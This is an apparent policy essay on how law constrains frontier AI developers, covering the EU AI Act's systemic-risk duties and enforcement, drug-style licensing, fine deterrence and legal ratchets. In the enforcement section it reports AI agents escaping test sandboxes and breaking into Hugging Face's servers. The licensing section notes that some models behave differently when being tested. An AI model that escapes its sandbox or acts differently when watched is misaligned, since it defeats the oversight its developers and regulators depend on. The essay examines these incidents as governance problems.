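None of the bans forbids a company from training or releasing a model on the grounds that it is too capable. The Act addresses that danger through duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of such harms includes chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control.

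The trigger for these duties is fairly objective. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model should be exempt, but the Commission decides. Computing operations are fairly easy to count, so the developer has little room to misstate the figure. But they are a crude measure of danger, since a better training method can produce a more dangerous model with less computing power.

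The duties are much less exact. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a developer to evaluate its model, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. It does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of that gap. A developer that signs its safety chapter promises to go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, and to report on those risks to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for these models. But the developer decides in its own framework what counts as acceptable. European law therefore also relies on developers' frameworks, but here an outside authority can judge them inadequate.

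Signing the Code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. A developer that abandoned the Code would also remain bound by Article 55, but would lose a convenient way of proving compliance. Anthropic's duty to pause, by contrast, ended when it removed the pause promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

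Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under the provision reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 93*. If a developer offers to reduce a risk during talks with the AI Office, the same provision lets the Commission make that offer binding by decision. The developer would still have chosen the wording, but it could no longer withdraw the commitment as it could a voluntary policy.

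### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The Office sent one set to leading developers, asking about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models already on sale, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

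The break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's similar incidents then gave the office its first hard case. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. In early November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall view and had sometimes learned of cases from the press.

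Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expect formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests. The Commission has not publicly fined anyone under these rules or taken a model off the market.

It may also lack jurisdiction over the incidents. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. "Testing in real world conditions" is not excluded, but the Act defines it as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not readily describe agents escaping from a sandbox. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official interprets the Act differently, saying that it does not govern the test but begins to apply if the model gets out and affects the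 EU market.

This reading is sensible as policy but fits the text poorly, because breaking into someone's servers does not obviously count as placing a model on the market. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale. If a developer later sold the model in Europe, or had already done so, the Commission could argue that the developer's risk assessment was inadequate. A model that stayed inside the company would be harder to regulate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the duties to models used internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others. That might cover a model that writes a company's software, but a court would have to decide whether it covers one that only does research.

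These gaps matter because much of the danger in 2026 came from models in testing, and a law that applies only once a model is sold cannot prevent accidents before then.

### Forbidden until someone permits it

New medicines are under much tighter control. An American company that wants to try a drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. The company then usually tests the drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, and then hundreds or thousands. It may sell the drug only after the FDA has reviewed the results and approved the drug.

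The default used to be weaker. A 1938 law, passed after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, let a company start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 the agency gave the application for thalidomide to Frances Kelsey, who repeatedly found it incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time the company gave up, doctors elsewhere had linked the drug to thousands of severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug works and get the FDA's approval before selling it, so that protecting the public would not depend on one official's persistence.

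The AI Act is closer to the 1938 law, but it has no waiting period. A developer reports on its model and releases it, and the Commission has to find a reason to intervene. A staff shortage at the AI Office therefore leaves models on sale, while one at the FDA keeps drugs off the market. Under a licensing system, OpenAI could not have decided for itself that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

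Licensing has serious drawbacks. Patients can die while a useful drug awaits approval, and a regulator may be too cautious because the public blames it more for a harmful drug than for a missing one. A regulator can also be too lenient. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although nearly all its outside advisers thought the evidence of benefit too weak. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's review work.

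AI would be harder to license than drugs. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but developers revise their models constantly, and some recent models behave differently when they are being tested. The FDA has nevertheless made licensing work for narrow AI systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) counts more than 1,250 medical devices with AI that the FDA had authorized by early 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Manufacturers can get approval in advance for specified later changes, which partly solves the problem of updates. None of those devices used generative AI, so the method remains untried on anything like a frontier model.

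Among laws on general-purpose AI, China's come closest to licensing. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment for many public generative AI services and register them, and in practice officials treat registration as permission to launch. Much of the assessment concerns political content. Sam Altman proposed an American licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, but Congress did not create one. No law in force in the United States or the EU is known to require a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that most measures to manage AI risk were still voluntary.

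### How large a fine would have to be

If nobody has to approve a release, the law depends on deterrence. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard analysis in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will break a rule if its gain *G* is greater than the fine *F* multiplied by the chance *p* of having to pay it. The rule deters the company only if

*p* × *F* > *G*

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider the gravity and duration of the breach. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

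OpenAI's finance chief said its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the figure near $70 billion, or about $5.8 billion a month. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, and skipping a required safety assessment would let the company release it a month earlier, the early release would bring in about $580 million.

| Penalty | Largest amount | Expected cost at a 10% chance | Chance needed to outweigh $580 million |
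|---|---|---|---|
| EU fine on turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $60 million | 97% |
| EU fine on turnover of $70 billion | $2.1 billion | $210 million | 28% |
| California, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | No chance is high enough |
| California, 100 violations | $100 million | $10 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | No chance is high enough |

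The two European rows differ because the fine depends on the previous year's turnover. If the Commission fined OpenAI in 2026, it would use the company's 2025 turnover. An estimate of $20 billion for that year is probably too high, since revenue was growing during the year. A company that more than triples its revenue in a year therefore faces a fine that is small compared with what it currently stands to gain.

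Even the larger fine would deter the early release only if the chance of its being imposed were at least 28 per cent, assuming the Commission set it at the maximum. The state penalties could not deter the release even if they were certain, unless a court found about 580 separate violations in California. They might still make a company file its reports on time, because filing costs little.

The estimate of the gain is rough and could be too high or too low. Running the model costs money, so the profit would be smaller than the revenue. But customers who switch to the first good model may stay for years, and a developer that believes the race is nearly over may value a month at far more than a month's sales. The fine may also arrive years later. However, a company found to have skipped a safety assessment would face harms that the table leaves out, including lawsuits and the departure of staff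 who cared about safety.

### Taking a model off the market

A company may decide that a breach is worth the fine, but an order to withdraw the model is meant to end the breach. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year, and argues that having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a one-time fine.

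How much an order would cost the developer depends on its scope. Suppose Europe supplies a fifth of the $70 billion, or about $1.2 billion a month. If the developer had to stop selling there altogether for three months, it would lose $3.5 billion, and a 17 per cent chance of this would outweigh the gain from early release. But if the order covered only the new model, customers could go back to the old one, and the developer would lose about $120 million a month, roughly what the new model was adding in Europe. This narrower order would deter less than the maximum fine, but it would end Europeans' exposure to the model.

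The Commission's power is also limited. It "requests" a withdrawal, and the sanction for refusing is another fine of up to 3 per cent. On these figures, a developer that refused would risk $2.1 billion to protect $14 billion of annual European sales. Refusal is still unlikely, since it would invite further penalties and frighten business customers. A withdrawal in Europe would also leave the model on sale elsewhere, and if the developer had published the weights, no order could retrieve the copies.

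### How governments lift their own limits

Legal limits bind developers more firmly than most promises, but a government can still lift them. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it by signature alone on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

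The EU needed more people to agree before it could loosen the AI Act. The Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, by a period that depended on when technical standards became available. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal nine days before the first of these rules were due to apply, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). The amendment postponed those rules to December 2027 and the rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

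The campaign group EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the change weakens the Act and will encourage industry to lobby for more such changes. Companies that had prepared early gained nothing from it and will have less reason to do so next time. But the same amendment added the ban on non-consensual sexual images and did not change the duties for the most powerful models. The Commission's powers over those models took effect on schedule.

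In the United States, a federal law could override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on most of them from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state statute, however, and California's act has survived so far.

Industry often has more influence before a bill becomes law than after. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that set a ceiling by barring large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Repeat violations carried penalties of up to $30 million. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and the governor negotiated changes. The final act omits the ban and caps the penalty for repeat violations at $3 million.

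Later that year investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation. The sponsor of the RAISE Act was one of its first targets. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. A developer can therefore spend money to loosen or tighten a legal limit, but it cannot change the limit on its own.

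Foreign governments can also pressure the Commission. Soares recounts that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law. Such pressure gives the Commission a reason to be cautious with OpenAI and Anthropic that is unrelated to the evidence against them.

A developer can avoid the AI Act only by giving up European customers, not by moving its offices. Companies do sometimes withhold a product from the EU. Meta said in 2024 that it would not offer its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, there because the rules were too unpredictable. Withholding one model is easier for a developer than giving up all its European business. It can still train and test its models outside the EU, and the Act's exclusion for research already leaves a gap in its coverage of those activities.

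These limits are also choices, but governments make them. A developer that wants to escape a limit has to persuade a president, a legislature or a court, usually in public and without knowing whether it will succeed. The protection is weakest where one official can lift the limit and agrees with the developer.

### Laws that can only tighten

Legislators have tried to make some protections impossible to weaken. American law, for instance, forbids the Department of Energy from lowering an efficiency standard for household appliances once it has set one. In January 2001, the Clinton administration raised the standard for air conditioners. The Bush administration tried to replace it with a looser one, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that it could not. This ratchet binds the department but not Congress, which cancelled a recent standard for gas water heaters in 2025.

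French environmental law shows the same difference, because a ratchet set by statute bound the government but not Parliament. A 2016 statute established the principle that environmental protection may only improve. The following year, France's highest administrative court relied on it to annul parts of a government decree that had exempted some leisure developments from environmental assessment. The same statute banned neonicotinoids, pesticides harmful to bees. In 2020 Parliament let sugar beet growers use them again for a time, and the Constitutional Council allowed it. The exemption ended after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that member states could not depart from a European ban in this way. Parliament had to comply because it could not change EU law by itself.

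Trade agreements use ratchets between states. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994, a country could keep certain existing restrictions on foreign investors, but once it loosened one, it could not tighten it again. If it raised a limit on foreign ownership from 40 to 60 per cent, it could not later lower the limit below 60. Another member, or in some cases an investor, could bring a claim before a tribunal. A state can still withdraw from such a treaty, but it then loses the treaty's other benefits.

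These ratchets usually limit regulation, and one could affect AI. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 bars its members from requiring access to a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling software. Regulators may still require access for a specific investigation, but a licensing system that required every foreign developer to disclose its source code before release might conflict with the rule.

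Constitutions can go further by making some rules unamendable. Since 1949, Germany's Basic Law has forbidden amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. No German government has seriously tried to abolish either, so the rule has not faced a hard test. Honduras's constitution contained an unamendable ban on presidential re-election, but in 2015 the country's Supreme Court declared the ban inapplicable, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later. Hart's point about parliaments applies here, since a limit on lawmakers lasts only while judges and officials treat it as law.

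A legislature could use the same method for AI by letting a regulator strengthen safeguards but not weaken them, a power the legislature would keep for itself. It would have to choose carefully what the ratchet protects. If the EU could never raise its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act would eventually impose its heaviest duties on cheap and harmless models. A rule that protection against theft may never become weaker for a model of a given ability would stay suitable for longer. But an official would have to decide whether a new security system was as strong as the old one, a judgement Anthropic now makes for itself about its classifiers.
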